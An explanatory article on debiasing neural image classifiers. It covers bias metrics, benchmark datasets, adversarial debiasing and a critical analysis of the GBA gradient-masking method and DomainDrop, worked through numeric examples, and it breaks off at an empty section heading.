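# Debiasing neural classifiers by suppressing the features a bias model relies on

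## Spurious correlations, bias predictors and adversarial debiasing

Debiasing a neural classifier means training it so that its predictions depend on what defines a class, not on something that accompanies the class in the training data. If every boat in the training images is on water, and nothing else is, a classifier can score well by recognising water. The link between boats and water is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but not in general, and the classifier fails on a boat in a dry dock. One family of remedies trains a second predictor to detect the misleading attribute, finds which of the network's internal features that predictor uses, and suppresses those features in the classifier. Kurmi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) proposed one such method, GBA, in *Gradient Based Activations for Accurate Bias-Free Learning* to improve on an older technique called adversarial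 debiasing.

### Horses, deer and colour

Kurmi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which most horses appear in colour and most deer in greyscale. If 95% of the horses are in colour and 95% of the deer are in greyscale, the rule "colour means horse, greyscale means deer" labels 95% of the training photographs correctly. A network that has found this rule gains little more from learning the shapes of the animals. Colour is the bias attribute, and the colour horses and greyscale deer are bias-aligned examples because they follow the dominant link between colour and animal. The network is likely to mislabel the greyscale horses and colour deer, which are called bias-conflicting examples because they break that link.

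In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) state the condition in terms of entropy, saying that an attribute can bias a dataset when knowing the attribute leaves little uncertainty about the class. In the horse and deer example, knowing whether a photograph is in colour cuts the uncertainty about the animal from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits.

A strong correlation does not always harm a classifier. Nam and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the examples of each digit had the colour assigned to that digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour. On test data without the correlation, the digit network reached 50.3% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unskewed data. The colour network reached 99.97%, compared with 100%. They interpret this to mean that a bias attribute causes harm when it is easier to learn than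 the class, as colour is easier to learn than shape.

### Bias gap and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide all this, because a test set with the same skew as the training set contains few photographs that would expose the shortcut. Researchers therefore score aligned and conflicting examples apart. Take 100 test photographs of each kind and two invented classifiers:

| | Colour horses | Greyscale deer | Greyscale horses | Colour deer | Bias gap | Worst-group accuracy |
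| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier A | 96% | 94% | 70% | 84% | 18 points | 70% |
| Classifier B | 95% | 75% | 75% | 95% | 0 points | 75% |

The bias gap is the accuracy on bias-aligned examples minus the accuracy on bias-conflicting examples. Classifier A gets 95% of the aligned photographs right and 77% of the conflicting ones, so its bias gap is 18 points. On a test set with 95% aligned and 5% conflicting examples, like the training data, its average accuracy would still be 94.1%.

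Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across all combinations of class and bias attribute. Classifier B shows why it helps to report this alongside the bias gap. Its bias gap is zero because its errors fall equally on the aligned and conflicting sides, yet it does 20 points worse on greyscale photographs than on colour ones. A classifier that performs poorly on every group can also have a bias gap of zero.

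### Five recurring datasets

| Dataset | Class to predict | Bias attribute | Skew in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10S | ten kinds of object | colour or greyscale | five classes 95% colour, five 95% greyscale |
| CIFAR-I | the same ten kinds | which image collection the picture comes from | 95% to 5% |
| Colored MNIST | digit, 0 to 9 | one of ten colours | 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5% bias-aligned |
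| CelebA | blond hair, or heavy makeup | gender | 94% of blond people are women |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 95% to 5% |

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10S, which has 50,000 small training images, 5,000 per class. Its test set consists of a colour copy and a greyscale copy of the same pictures. A standard network trained on CIFAR-10S scored 89.0% on the colour copy, while a network trained only on greyscale images scored 93.0%. The standard network did worse even though its skewed training set contained more information. CIFAR-I replaces the greyscale images with ImageNet pictures of similar objects, so the difference between the two sources is subtler than the presence or absence of colour.

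For Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues pair each digit with a colour, vary the shade at random, and give each bias-conflicting digit one of the other nine colours. Their test set has equal numbers of every pairing of digit and colour, so only a tenth of it is bias-aligned, and accuracy on it is close to accuracy on conflicting examples. An ordinary network's accuracy falls from 77.6% to 35.3% as the aligned share of the training data rises from 95% to 99.5%.

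CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 attributes. Its gender imbalance was not introduced deliberately and is large only among blond people. According to the group counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), the training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, but 71,629 non-blond women and 66,874 non-blond men. If the shortcut is "women are blond and men are not", then non-blond women count as bias-conflicting, although they are the largest group. Bias-conflicting examples are therefore rare only among blond people.

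*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Standard training gave 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The networks fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group but generalized poorly to new images from the rare groups.

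The obvious remedy is to show the network the rare examples more often. On CIFAR-10S, Wang and colleagues found that this raised accuracy only from 88.5% to 89.1%, and on the ImageNet variant it lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6%. On the much larger CelebA, it beat every other method they tried. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of repetition and variety separately. On Colored MNIST, filling half of every training batch with digits whose color broke the usual pattern, drawn from a small pool, gave 67.2% accuracy. Drawing such digits at a rate of only 1%, but from a pool five times as varied, gave 78.0%. Repeating examples does not make up for missing variety, which is a reason to look for methods that act on the network's features.

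These benchmarks are still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports average and worst-group accuracy on a coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. It also gives reason for caution about them, because a competing method with slightly better worst-group accuracy on the original data lost about 34.7% when the mix of examples inside the minority group changed.

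### Encoders, features and gradients

In a neural classifier, the encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the classifier proper turns these features into a score for each class. A single feature rarely represents only one thing. In a network trained on the skewed photographs, for example, the same feature may increase for either a mane or a strong green color.

A second predictor can take the same features as input and output a score for "colour". The gradient of that score with respect to a feature measures how fast the score changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. If the score is 2 times feature 1 minus 0.5 times feature 2, the gradient is 2 for feature 1, −0.5 for feature 2 and 0 for any other feature. In a deeper predictor the gradient differs from image to image, but a single backward pass computes it for all features. Masking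 methods such as GBA use the gradient as evidence of which features the predictor relied on.

That evidence can mislead in both directions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an example in which the gradient misses a feature. Let the output be 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1 but levels off at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though x produced the whole change.

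The opposite error is to credit a feature that carries no information about the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a case that is easy to adapt to the photographs. Suppose feature 1 equals a colour signal minus the brightness of the scene, and feature 2 equals the brightness, which is unrelated to whether the photograph is in colour. Adding the two recovers the colour signal exactly. The gradient of this sum is 1 for both features, although feature 2 alone carries no information about colour. Statisticians call feature 2 a suppressor variable because it cancels noise in another variable. This differs from suppressing features with a mask.

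More generally, gradient methods compute associations. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. The gradient also belongs to the second predictor, so the classifier may not use a feature that matters to a predictor of colour, or it may need that feature to tell a horse from a deer.

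### Two kinds of bias predictor

A bias predictor is any auxiliary model that captures the bias, and two kinds are common. A discriminator uses labels for the bias attribute and learns to predict from the encoder's features whether an image is "colour" or "greyscale". A biased model needs only the class labels, such as "horse" or "deer", and is trained in a way that strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. Its mistakes then help identify the bias-conflicting examples.

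The discriminator requires the person building the system to know what the bias is and label it for every training image. The biased model removes this requirement by assuming that whatever the network learns easily is the bias.

### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing uses a discriminator to remove information about the bias attribute from the features. It usually does this with a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* to help a classifier trained on one source of images, such as synthetic pictures, work on another, such as real photographs. They trained the discriminator to tell the two sources apart, whereas debiasing methods train it to predict the bias attribute.

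Write Lc for the classifier's loss, which is high when it names the wrong animal, and Ld for the discriminator's loss, which is high when it gets colour and greyscale wrong. The total cost is

Lc − λLd

where λ is a positive number that the researcher sets. The encoder and the classifier minimise this cost. The discriminator maximises it, and since it has no influence on Lc, that amounts to minimising its own loss Ld. One training step runs as follows:

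1. The encoder turns a batch of photographs into features, and both the classifier and the discriminator receive them.
2. The classifier adjusts its parameters to lower Lc, and the discriminator adjusts its own to lower Ld.
3. The gradients of both losses travel back towards the encoder. The gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the discriminator. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward, and on the way back it multiplies the discriminator's gradient by −λ.
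4. The encoder adds the two gradients and updates its parameters θ, with learning rate μ: θ ← θ − μ(∂Lc/∂θ − λ ∂Ld/∂θ).

To illustrate the reversal, suppose that raising a certain feature would lower the classifier's loss at a rate of 0.2 and the discriminator's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the encoder receives a gradient of −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 for that feature, and gradient descent lowers it. With λ = 0.2, the gradient is −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, and gradient descent raises the feature. So λ controls how much reduction in the classifier's loss the encoder forgoes to hinder the discriminator.

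If training succeeds completely, the features of colour and greyscale photographs have the same distribution. No predictor can then tell them apart from those features, so with equal numbers of both, the discriminator is right half the time. A classifier that reads only those features cannot use the difference between colour and greyscale either.

A discriminator can fail to predict the bias attribute because it is too weak, even when the features still encode that attribute. Wang and colleagues checked for this on CIFAR-10S by training new linear classifiers to predict colour from the learned features. Their accuracy was 99.0% before adversarial training and 78.2% after it, still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so much of the colour information remained.

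Accuracy often fell too. In the same study, two versions of adversarial training scored 83.8% and 84.1% on CIFAR-10S, against 88.5% for ordinary training, and both lost more than five points on the ImageNet variant. On CelebA, mean average precision, which summarises how well the network ranks images for each attribute, fell from 74.7% to 71.9%. Kurmi and colleagues, who blame the discriminator's use of class cues, found that the bias gap on CIFAR-10S fell from 12.45 points to 0.37 while mean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 86.8%. Accuracy rose by about four points on conflicting images but fell by nearly eight on aligned ones.

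Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy, however. Kurmi and colleagues report that it raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-I from 78.7% to 80.6%, whereas Wang and colleagues saw a clear drop on their ImageNet variant. Kurmi's group also found modest gains on Colored MNIST and CelebA. The two groups implemented adversarial training differently, so margins over "the adversarial baseline" are hard to compare between their papers.

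### Independence within each class

Adversarial debiasing in this form requires features that are independent of the bias attribute across the whole training set. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, argue that this requirement is too strict. On the skewed photographs, a perfect classifier that uses only the animal's shape would still predict "horse" mostly for colour images, because most of the horses are in colour. Its output correlates with colour even though it doesn't use colour, so a loss that enforces independence penalises it.

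Their alternative is to require independence within each class, so that the features carry no information about colour among horses or among deer. Reimers and colleagues prove for the linear case that an optimal classifier meets this condition but violates unconditional independence. Let S be the true signal, here the animal's shape. The label and the optimal classifier's output are both multiples of S. In the biased training data, the bias attribute is a multiple of S plus an unrelated part, so its covariance with the output is nonzero. Subtracting what the label explains from the output and the bias attribute leaves nothing of the output, so the covariance becomes zero.

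They tested the idea on 600 tiny images of crosses and squares. In the training set, every cross was green and every square violet. With shape as the class, ordinary training averaged 81.9% on unbiased test images over 100 runs. Four earlier adversarial methods scored between 73.6% and 77.1%, and three versions of the conditional method scored between 84.0% and 85.4%. The effect of conditioning is clearer when the loss function stays the same. With a loss based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, conditioning on the class raised the score from 58.3% to 84.0%.

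The conditional method's advantage over ordinary training was smaller on photographs of cats and dogs, with fur colour as the bias attribute. It beat ordinary training for seven of eight partly skewed training sets, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, over three runs each. When fur colour perfectly predicted class, it scored 1.2 points below ordinary training in one direction of the skew and 0.4 points above in the other.

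The proof also covers only bias introduced by data collection. Reimers and colleagues give an example it does not cover, a system that predicts absence from work. Pregnancy gives sex a real effect on absence, so the two would remain linked even in a perfectly collected dataset.

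## The case for masking according to whether the bias predictor is right

GBA changes which features reach the classifier but keeps the ordinary adversarial loss, unlike conditional adversarial debiasing, which changes the kind of independence that the loss enforces. For every training image, GBA checks whether the discriminator predicted the bias attribute correctly. If the prediction was correct, GBA masks the features that supported it, so the classifier doesn't see them. If the prediction was incorrect, GBA passes those features on and masks the ones that counted against it. Kurmi and colleagues derived this rule from an analysis of what a discriminator learns on skewed data.

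### How a colour discriminator learns to recognise animals

On the horse and deer photographs, the discriminator can score 95% without any colour information by answering "colour" for every horse and "greyscale" for every deer. In CIFAR-10S, this strategy fails on only 250 training images per class, the ones that break the link between class and colour. Kurmi and colleagues give the example of a set of mostly grey digits in which the only coloured ones are 4s and 6s, so recognising a 4 or a 6 helps to predict whether a digit is coloured.

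This puts adversarial training in conflict with the classifier. The encoder receives a reversed gradient for every feature that helps the discriminator. A feature that detects manes can help the discriminator as much as one that detects saturated colour, but the classifier needs the mane feature to tell horses from deer. Kurmi and colleagues argue that adversarial debiasing loses accuracy because it damages such features.

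The conflict could be severe. With equal numbers of horses and deer and the 95% skew, a network whose answers are fully independent of colour can label at most 55% of the training photographs correctly. Such a network labels the same share p of colour and greyscale photographs as horses. Among the colour photographs, it can correctly label at most p as horses and 0.05 as deer. Among the greyscale ones, it can correctly label at most 0.05 as horses and 1 − p as deer. The two totals average 0.55 for any value of p. The same limit applies to CIFAR-10S, because half of its classes are mostly colour and half mostly greyscale, and a correct class label also places an image in the correct half. The adversarial network that Kurmi and colleagues trained scored about 87% on both aligned and conflicting test images, so it was probably far from independent of colour.

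Wang and colleagues had already described a similar difficulty, redundant encoding, in which other attributes can stand in for the one a researcher wants to remove. In their example, a bank wants to assess a loan application without regard to gender. The word "nurse" in the employment history suggests that the applicant is a woman, but the bank needs that history to assess the loan. When they plotted the features of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10S network, the colour and greyscale images overlapped as intended, but the boundaries between object classes had also blurred.

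Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests another cause of the lost accuracy. They trained a classifier on colour images only, so its training data contained no link between colour and class, and then trained a linear predictor to tell colour from greyscale using the classifier's features. The predictor reached 82%. Colour information therefore arises in the features even without skew, and they infer that removing it would harm classification in any case. If so, class cues in the discriminator account for only part of the lost accuracy.

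### Discriminator accuracy on aligned and conflicting images

Kurmi and colleagues support their diagnosis with plots of the discriminator's accuracy on CIFAR-10S, split into aligned and conflicting images. They compare three ways of training the encoder:

| Training of the encoder | Accuracy on aligned images | Accuracy on conflicting images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | high | lower than on aligned images |
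| Adversarial | lower than with ordinary training | below chance |
| Adversarial with GBA | stays high | near zero |

With ordinary training, the gap between the two columns suggests that the bias predictor is using class cues. Recognising a deer helps it predict "greyscale" when the deer is greyscale and hurts when the deer is in colour. Only colour information can produce a correct answer on a colour deer, so Kurmi and colleagues use accuracy on conflicting images to measure how much bias the features contain. Accuracy over the whole test set would mix colour information with class cues.

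A discriminator that recognises only the animal is right on every aligned image and wrong on every conflicting one, so its accuracy on conflicting images can fall below chance. According to Kurmi and colleagues, the discriminator relies more on class cues as adversarial training removes colour from the features, and these lead it to predict the wrong attribute on conflicting images. Under plain adversarial training, its accuracy on aligned images falls as well, which they interpret as damage to the class features. With GBA, accuracy on aligned images stays high, while accuracy on conflicting images drops almost to zero.

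We would expect that last pattern if the features revealed the animal but carried no colour information within each class, which is the condition Reimers and colleagues proposed. But the pattern doesn't prove that the condition holds. Among horses, colour outnumbers greyscale by 19 to 1, so a discriminator trained on the skewed data should predict "greyscale" for a horse only when the evidence for greyscale is stronger than 19 to 1. If the features contained a colour signal that was right 90% of the time, the evidence would be only 9 to 1, and the best possible discriminator would still predict "colour" for every horse. It would score zero on conflicting images even though the features revealed colour fairly well. A better test, which the GBA paper doesn't report, would train a new predictor on equal numbers of colour and greyscale images from each class.

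### Two premises about right and wrong predictions

GBA sorts features by whether the discriminator predicts the bias attribute correctly, which depends on two premises. The first is that a correct prediction means the discriminator attended to features correlated with the bias attribute, which the classifier should not use. The second is that an incorrect prediction means it attended to features that contain no bias information and are correlated with the class, so the classifier can safely learn from them. For example, if the discriminator predicts "greyscale" for a colour image of a deer, it has presumably responded to the deer.

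How well the premises hold depends on whether the image is aligned or conflicting:

| Photograph | Discriminator right | Discriminator wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greyscale deer (aligned) | it used colour, class cues or both | neither colour nor class cues explain the error |
| Colour deer (conflicting) | it used colour | it probably used class cues |

The premises are plausible on conflicting images, which make up 5% of the training data, because colour and class point to different answers there. On the other 95%, colour and class point to the same answer, so we cannot tell from a correct prediction which of them the discriminator used. The diagnosis implies that it often used class cues. If the discriminator predicts "greyscale" for a greyscale deer because it has detected antlers, the prediction is correct, and GBA then hides the antler feature from the classifier.

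Kurmi and colleagues partly answer this. Their phrase "features correlated with the bias attribute" is broad enough to include antlers, and they give a second reason for masking, which is that it keeps the adversarial loss from degrading such class features. The classifier can still learn about antlers from colour deer, because the feature isn't masked when the discriminator is wrong. A discriminator that relies on class cues would therefore shift the learning of those cues towards the conflicting images.

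Things other than class cues can also cause errors. A colour photograph of a deer in fog has little colour, and a discriminator might classify it as greyscale for that reason. The features that caused this error would be colour features, and GBA would pass them to the classifier as if they described the deer.

### The masking rule

GBA uses the encoder, classifier and discriminator of ordinary adversarial debiasing and adds a mask between the encoder and the classifier. In the notation of Kurmi and colleagues, slightly simplified, the steps for one training image are:

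1. The encoder computes the features f. The discriminator turns them into one score, called a logit, for each value of the bias attribute, here "colour" and "greyscale".
2. GBA takes the highest logit, ŷ, which belongs to the attribute that the discriminator predicts.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient g = ∂ŷ/∂f, which has one entry for each feature.
4. GBA compares the prediction with the true bias label and sets an indicator, ind, to +1 if they match and −1 if they differ.
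5. The mask a is 0 for every feature where g × ind is greater than zero, and 1 for every other feature.
6. Multiplying features and mask element by element gives the classifier's input, f × a.
7. Training continues with the adversarial cost Lc − λLd.

Suppose the encoder produces four features and the discriminator predicts "colour":

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
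| Value | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient of the top logit | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Classifier's input if the prediction is right | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Classifier's input if the prediction is wrong | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the photograph is in colour, the indicator is +1 and the products have the same signs as the gradients. Features 1 and 3 supported the prediction, so the mask is (0, 1, 0, 1). If the photograph is greyscale, the indicator is −1, every sign flips and the mask becomes (1, 0, 1, 0). The two masks are complements, except that a feature with a gradient of zero passes in both.

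GBA always computes the gradient for the attribute that the discriminator predicted, even when the prediction is wrong. If the discriminator classifies a greyscale image of a horse as "colour", GBA therefore looks for the features that led to that prediction. According to the premise about incorrect predictions, these are horse features.

### Only the sign of the gradient counts

In the example, GBA treats features 1 and 3 identically, although feature 1's gradient is eight times as large. Changing feature 3's gradient from 0.1 to 0.001 would make no difference, but changing it to −0.001 would reverse how GBA treats the feature. A tiny change in the gradient can therefore determine whether GBA keeps or removes a feature that barely affects the discriminator.

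Kurmi and colleagues interpret positive gradients as a sign of use, citing the technique introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that support a network's prediction. It averages the gradient of a class score over each feature map, multiplies the map by that average, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. The result therefore depends on both the size of the gradient and the strength of the feature. Applying the same product to the four features gives 1.6 for feature 1 and 0.05 for feature 3, a ratio of 32 to 1. GBA also treats positive gradients as support but discards the magnitudes.

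Using only the top logit causes another problem, because a prediction depends on the differences between logits. Suppose the "colour" logit is 2 times feature 1 plus feature 2, and the "greyscale" logit is feature 2 alone. Feature 2 contributes equally to both logits, so it does not affect which is higher. But its gradient for the top logit is 1 whichever logit that is, so GBA masks it after every correct prediction.

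### Enhancing a feature means letting it through

GBA's equations do not amplify any features, although the paper says features are enhanced after an incorrect prediction, and Kurmi and colleagues use the word "Emphasize" on their poster. The largest value in the mask is 1, so feature 1 in the example stays at 2.0 when GBA "enhances" it. Any emphasis is relative and comes from setting features 2 and 4 to zero.

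An earlier method by the same first author did scale features up. Kurmi, Kumar and Namboodiri (2019), in *Attending to Discriminative Certainty for Domain Adaptation*, adapted a classifier from one collection of images to another. Their discriminator distinguished the two collections and estimated its own uncertainty. They computed a weight w for each feature from the gradient of that uncertainty and multiplied the feature by 1 + w. With w = 0.25, a feature of 2.0 becomes 2.5.

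The 2019 method also boosted the features that made the discriminator certain, whereas GBA suppresses the features behind a correct prediction. The rationale for boosting was that backgrounds become similar across the two collections early in training, so for most of training the discriminator is certain about foreground objects, which the classifier needs. In both methods, whether the classifier should use the features identified by the discriminator's gradient depends on an assumption about what the discriminator has learned by that point.

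### The rule with two attributes

The rule has a simpler form when the bias attribute has only two values. Suppose that any feature that raises the "colour" logit lowers the "greyscale" logit by the same amount, and vice versa. A two-way discriminator can come close to this, since only the difference between its logits affects the loss.

For a colour photograph with the four features above, GBA masks features 1 and 3 if the discriminator correctly predicts "colour". If it wrongly predicts "greyscale", the gradients of the top logit are (−0.8, 0.3, −0.1, 0.6) and the indicator is −1. The products are (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6), so GBA again masks features 1 and 3. In effect, the rule masks every feature that raises the logit of the true attribute, whether or not the discriminator is right.

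The rule removes whatever evidence the discriminator has for each photograph's true colour, so GBA can be justified without guessing which features the discriminator relied on. However, the pattern of zeroed features could itself leak the colour to the classifier. With a linear discriminator, whose gradients are the same for every image, all colour photographs would reach the classifier with features 1 and 3 at zero, and all greyscale ones with features 2 and 4 at zero. In a deeper discriminator the gradients vary from image to image, which makes the pattern less regular.

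The simplification fails when the attribute has more than two values, as with the ten colours of Colored MNIST. If the bias predictor wrongly predicts red for a green digit, a feature that lowers the red logit doesn't necessarily raise the green one. The indicator and the premises behind it then matter.

### GBA-n and GBA-c

Kurmi and colleagues define two reduced versions of the rule to test whether the condition matters. GBA-n, or naive masking, removes the features that supported the prediction, whether right or wrong, which is the same as fixing the indicator at +1. GBA-c masks those features only after a correct prediction and leaves all features untouched after an incorrect one.

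| Classifier's input in the example | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GBA | (0, 1.0, 0, 1.5) | (2.0, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| GBA-n | (0, 1.0, 0, 1.5) | (0, 1.0, 0, 1.5) |
| GBA-c | (0, 1.0, 0, 1.5) | (2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 1.5) |

The three versions differ only on training images that the discriminator misclassifies. For example, it might classify a colour image of a deer as greyscale because of the antlers. GBA-n would then hide the antlers and keep the colour features, which is the worst outcome for debiasing. GBA-c would keep both the antlers and the colour features. GBA would keep the antlers and hide the features that indicated colour.

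If the discriminator is right on all aligned images and wrong on all conflicting ones, the choice between the versions affects 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10S. If it memorises the bias labels of the training set, the choice affects none, so the three versions are the same method. The accuracy plots don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they cover validation and test images, while the mask depends on predictions for training images.

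### The gradient that reaches the encoder

Masking a feature also changes how the encoder learns. When the mask sets feature 1 to zero, the classifier's output no longer depends on it, so the classifier's loss sends the encoder no gradient through that feature for that image. The gradient the feature receives from the discriminator depends on where the adversarial loss is applied.

In the earlier example, the classifier's gradient for a feature was −0.2 and the reversed gradient was +0.5, for a sum of 0.3. If GBA masks that feature and also computes the adversarial loss from the masked features, both gradients are zero, and training on that image doesn't push the feature up or down. This matches the claim that masking protects class features from the adversarial loss. But GBA also has to pass the unmasked features to the discriminator, because it needs the discriminator's prediction on them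 to build the mask. If GBA computes the adversarial loss from that prediction, the masked feature receives the full +0.5 with no classifier gradient to offset it, and gradient descent would lower the feature faster than plain adversarial training does.

The paper is ambiguous about whether the discriminator also uses the masked features. In the text, the masked features go into adversarial training "as discussed in previous section", which suggests that both the classifier and the discriminator use them. The caption to the method diagram mentions filtering only for the classifier's features. The high discriminator accuracy on aligned images under GBA fits the protective version better, though this evidence is indirect. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to choose between the two readings.

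### Masking at test time

The indicator requires the true bias label of every image. The discriminator already needs these labels during training, but a deployed classifier would usually not have them, so the rule cannot run unchanged on new photographs.

Kurmi and colleagues describe masking features "during the classifier training" but do not say what happens to the features at test time. They give no test procedure on the project page, where the paper refers readers for other details, or in the README of their code repository.

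The most natural interpretation is that GBA drops the mask after training and the classifier receives every feature. That would make the method usable without bias labels, but it would also change the classifier's input. In the worked example, the features add up to 5.0 without a mask and to 2.5 with either mask. Dropout, which sets random features to zero during training, corrects for this by rescaling, but the GBA equations include no such correction. The classifier would also receive combinations of features that it rarely or never received in training, including the colour features alongside the class features.

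Another option is to keep the mask and supply the true bias labels, which benchmark test sets contain. The test accuracy would then be that of a system that is told whether each photograph is in colour. A third option is to treat every prediction as correct, which means using GBA-n at test time. Since the discriminator is wrong on nearly all conflicting images under GBA, most of those images would get the complement of the mask GBA prescribes.

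*Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025), a later paper co-written by the same first author, states that its method uses bias labels only during training and that at test time the classifier receives the plain image features with no extra modules. The method trains a separate encoder for each known bias, then fine-tunes the main network with a penalty. For each bias, the penalty is on the squared component of the classification loss's gradient along the part of the bias encoder's output that is perpendicular to the image features. The penalty changes the network's parameters and sets no features to zero, so the classifier receives the same kind of input in fine-tuning as in testing.

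## The case for suppressing bias features on every example

GBA checks the discriminator's prediction before masking any features, because a discriminator trained on skewed data may be relying on the animal rather than the colour. Several other methods skip this check and treat every training image alike. Some score features against the true bias label, so the discriminator's prediction doesn't matter. Others build a bias predictor that gains little from class cues, or mask features so briefly that a mistake does little harm. Still others add the bias features during training so that the encoder doesn't need to learn them.

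### Dropping channels in proportion to domain evidence

*DomainDrop* (Guo, Qi and Shi, 2023) addresses domain generalisation, where a network trains on pictures from several sources, called domains, and is tested on a new one. For example, it might train on photographs, cartoons and paintings, then classify sketches. The domain takes the place of the bias attribute. Guo and colleagues examined the network's channels, each of which maps where in the image one learned detector responds. Many channels had average activations that differed widely between domains, which suggests that these channels respond to the style of a picture.

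DomainDrop finds such channels with a small discriminator that averages each channel over the image and passes the averages through one linear layer. A training step runs as follows:

1. DomainDrop picks one of the network's four main blocks at random, and the discriminator at that block receives its channels.
2. Each channel gets a score s = w × a, where a is its average activation and w is the discriminator's weight for the image's true domain.
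3. For each channel, DomainDrop draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and computes the key r^(1/s). It sets the third of the channels with the largest keys to zero.
4. The rest of the network classifies the image from the remaining channels.

Because the discriminator is linear, a channel's score is exactly the amount it adds to the true domain's logit, so the score's size matters as well as its sign. In the earlier four-feature example, features 1 and 3 have scores of 1.6 and 0.05. If both draw r = 0.5, their keys are about 0.65 and 0.000001, so feature 1 is far more likely to be removed. The formula requires positive scores. A negative score gives a key above 1, so a channel that lowers the true domain's logit would be removed first unless the implementation clips or shifts such scores.

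The best reason for not checking whether the discriminator's prediction is correct is that the scores use the true domain's weight. Suppose the discriminator mistakes a colour image of a deer for greyscale because of the antlers. The antler channel lowers the "colour" logit, so if negative scores are clipped to zero, it is not dropped, while the channels that indicate colour still can be. GBA gives the same result when the attribute has two values.

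In a greyscale image of a deer, though, the antlers raise the true attribute's logit, so DomainDrop would often remove them. This is less of a risk in domain generalisation than in a dataset like CIFAR-10S. If dogs are about as common among the sketches as among the photographs, recognising a dog does little to identify the domain. DomainDrop's results therefore come from a setting where the problem that motivated GBA is probably mild.

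DomainDrop, like ordinary dropout, is turned off at test time. Because it drops channels at random, most channels reach the classifier unmasked at some point in training. Guo and colleagues also run each image through the network twice with different random masks and add a consistency loss that penalises disagreement between the two predictions.

### Guided against unguided dropout

The gains over ordinary training were consistent. Each figure below is the average accuracy when each domain in turn serves as the unseen one:

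| Benchmark | Network | Ordinary training | DomainDrop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | ResNet-18 | 81.00% | 86.66% |
| PACS | ResNet-50 | 81.15% | 89.51% |
| OfficeHome | ResNet-18 | 63.59% | 66.59% |
| VLCS | ResNet-18 | 75.37% | 78.25% |
| DomainNet | ResNet-50 | 40.50% | 44.37% |

PACS contains images of seven classes in four styles. With the smaller network, more than half of the gain on PACS came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 71.67% to 84.83%. Accuracy on photographs rose by only 1.45 points.

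The discriminator's contribution is less clear. PLACE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, drops channels at random and reached 84.51% on PACS with ResNet-18, so unguided dropping accounts for about 3.5 points of DomainDrop's 5.7-point gain. The other 2.2 points combine the effect of guidance with that of other differences in training. Without the random choice of block and the consistency loss, DomainDrop scored 85.06%, only 0.55 points above PLACE. Replacing only the discriminator's scores with random numbers would show how much the discriminator contributed, but Guo and colleagues don't report such a run.

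They do show that guidance changes the features. By their measure, the largest gap in channel activations between training domains was 9.38 with ordinary training, 6.45 with PLACE and 5.15 with DomainDrop. The average gap to the unseen domain was 7.25, 6.17 and 4.09, respectively. So the discriminator helps remove domain information, though the corresponding gain in accuracy is modest.

Any kind of dropout may also do well on PACS. A method called RSC, which uses no discriminator and suppresses the features most important to the classifier's own prediction, scored 85.15% on PACS. On DomainBed, a standardised suite of five datasets, RSC averaged 62.7%, slightly below ordinary training at 63.3%, while DomainDrop averaged 66.5%.

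Adversarial training could also account for part of DomainDrop's gain. Guo and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer before each discriminator and say it cuts off the discriminator's gradient. But they give the layer a weight of 0.25, which suggests that some reversed gradient still reaches the encoder.

Their theoretical argument is an upper bound on the error in the unseen domain. The bound adds up the error on the training domains, the distance between the unseen domain's channel activations and those of the closest mixture of training domains, the largest distance between any two training domains, and terms for sample size and the best achievable error. Dropping domain-sensitive channels should shrink the two distances, but the total may not fall, because some of those channels could also help predict the class, and losing them could raise the error on the training domains.

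### A teacher that sees only the sensitive attribute

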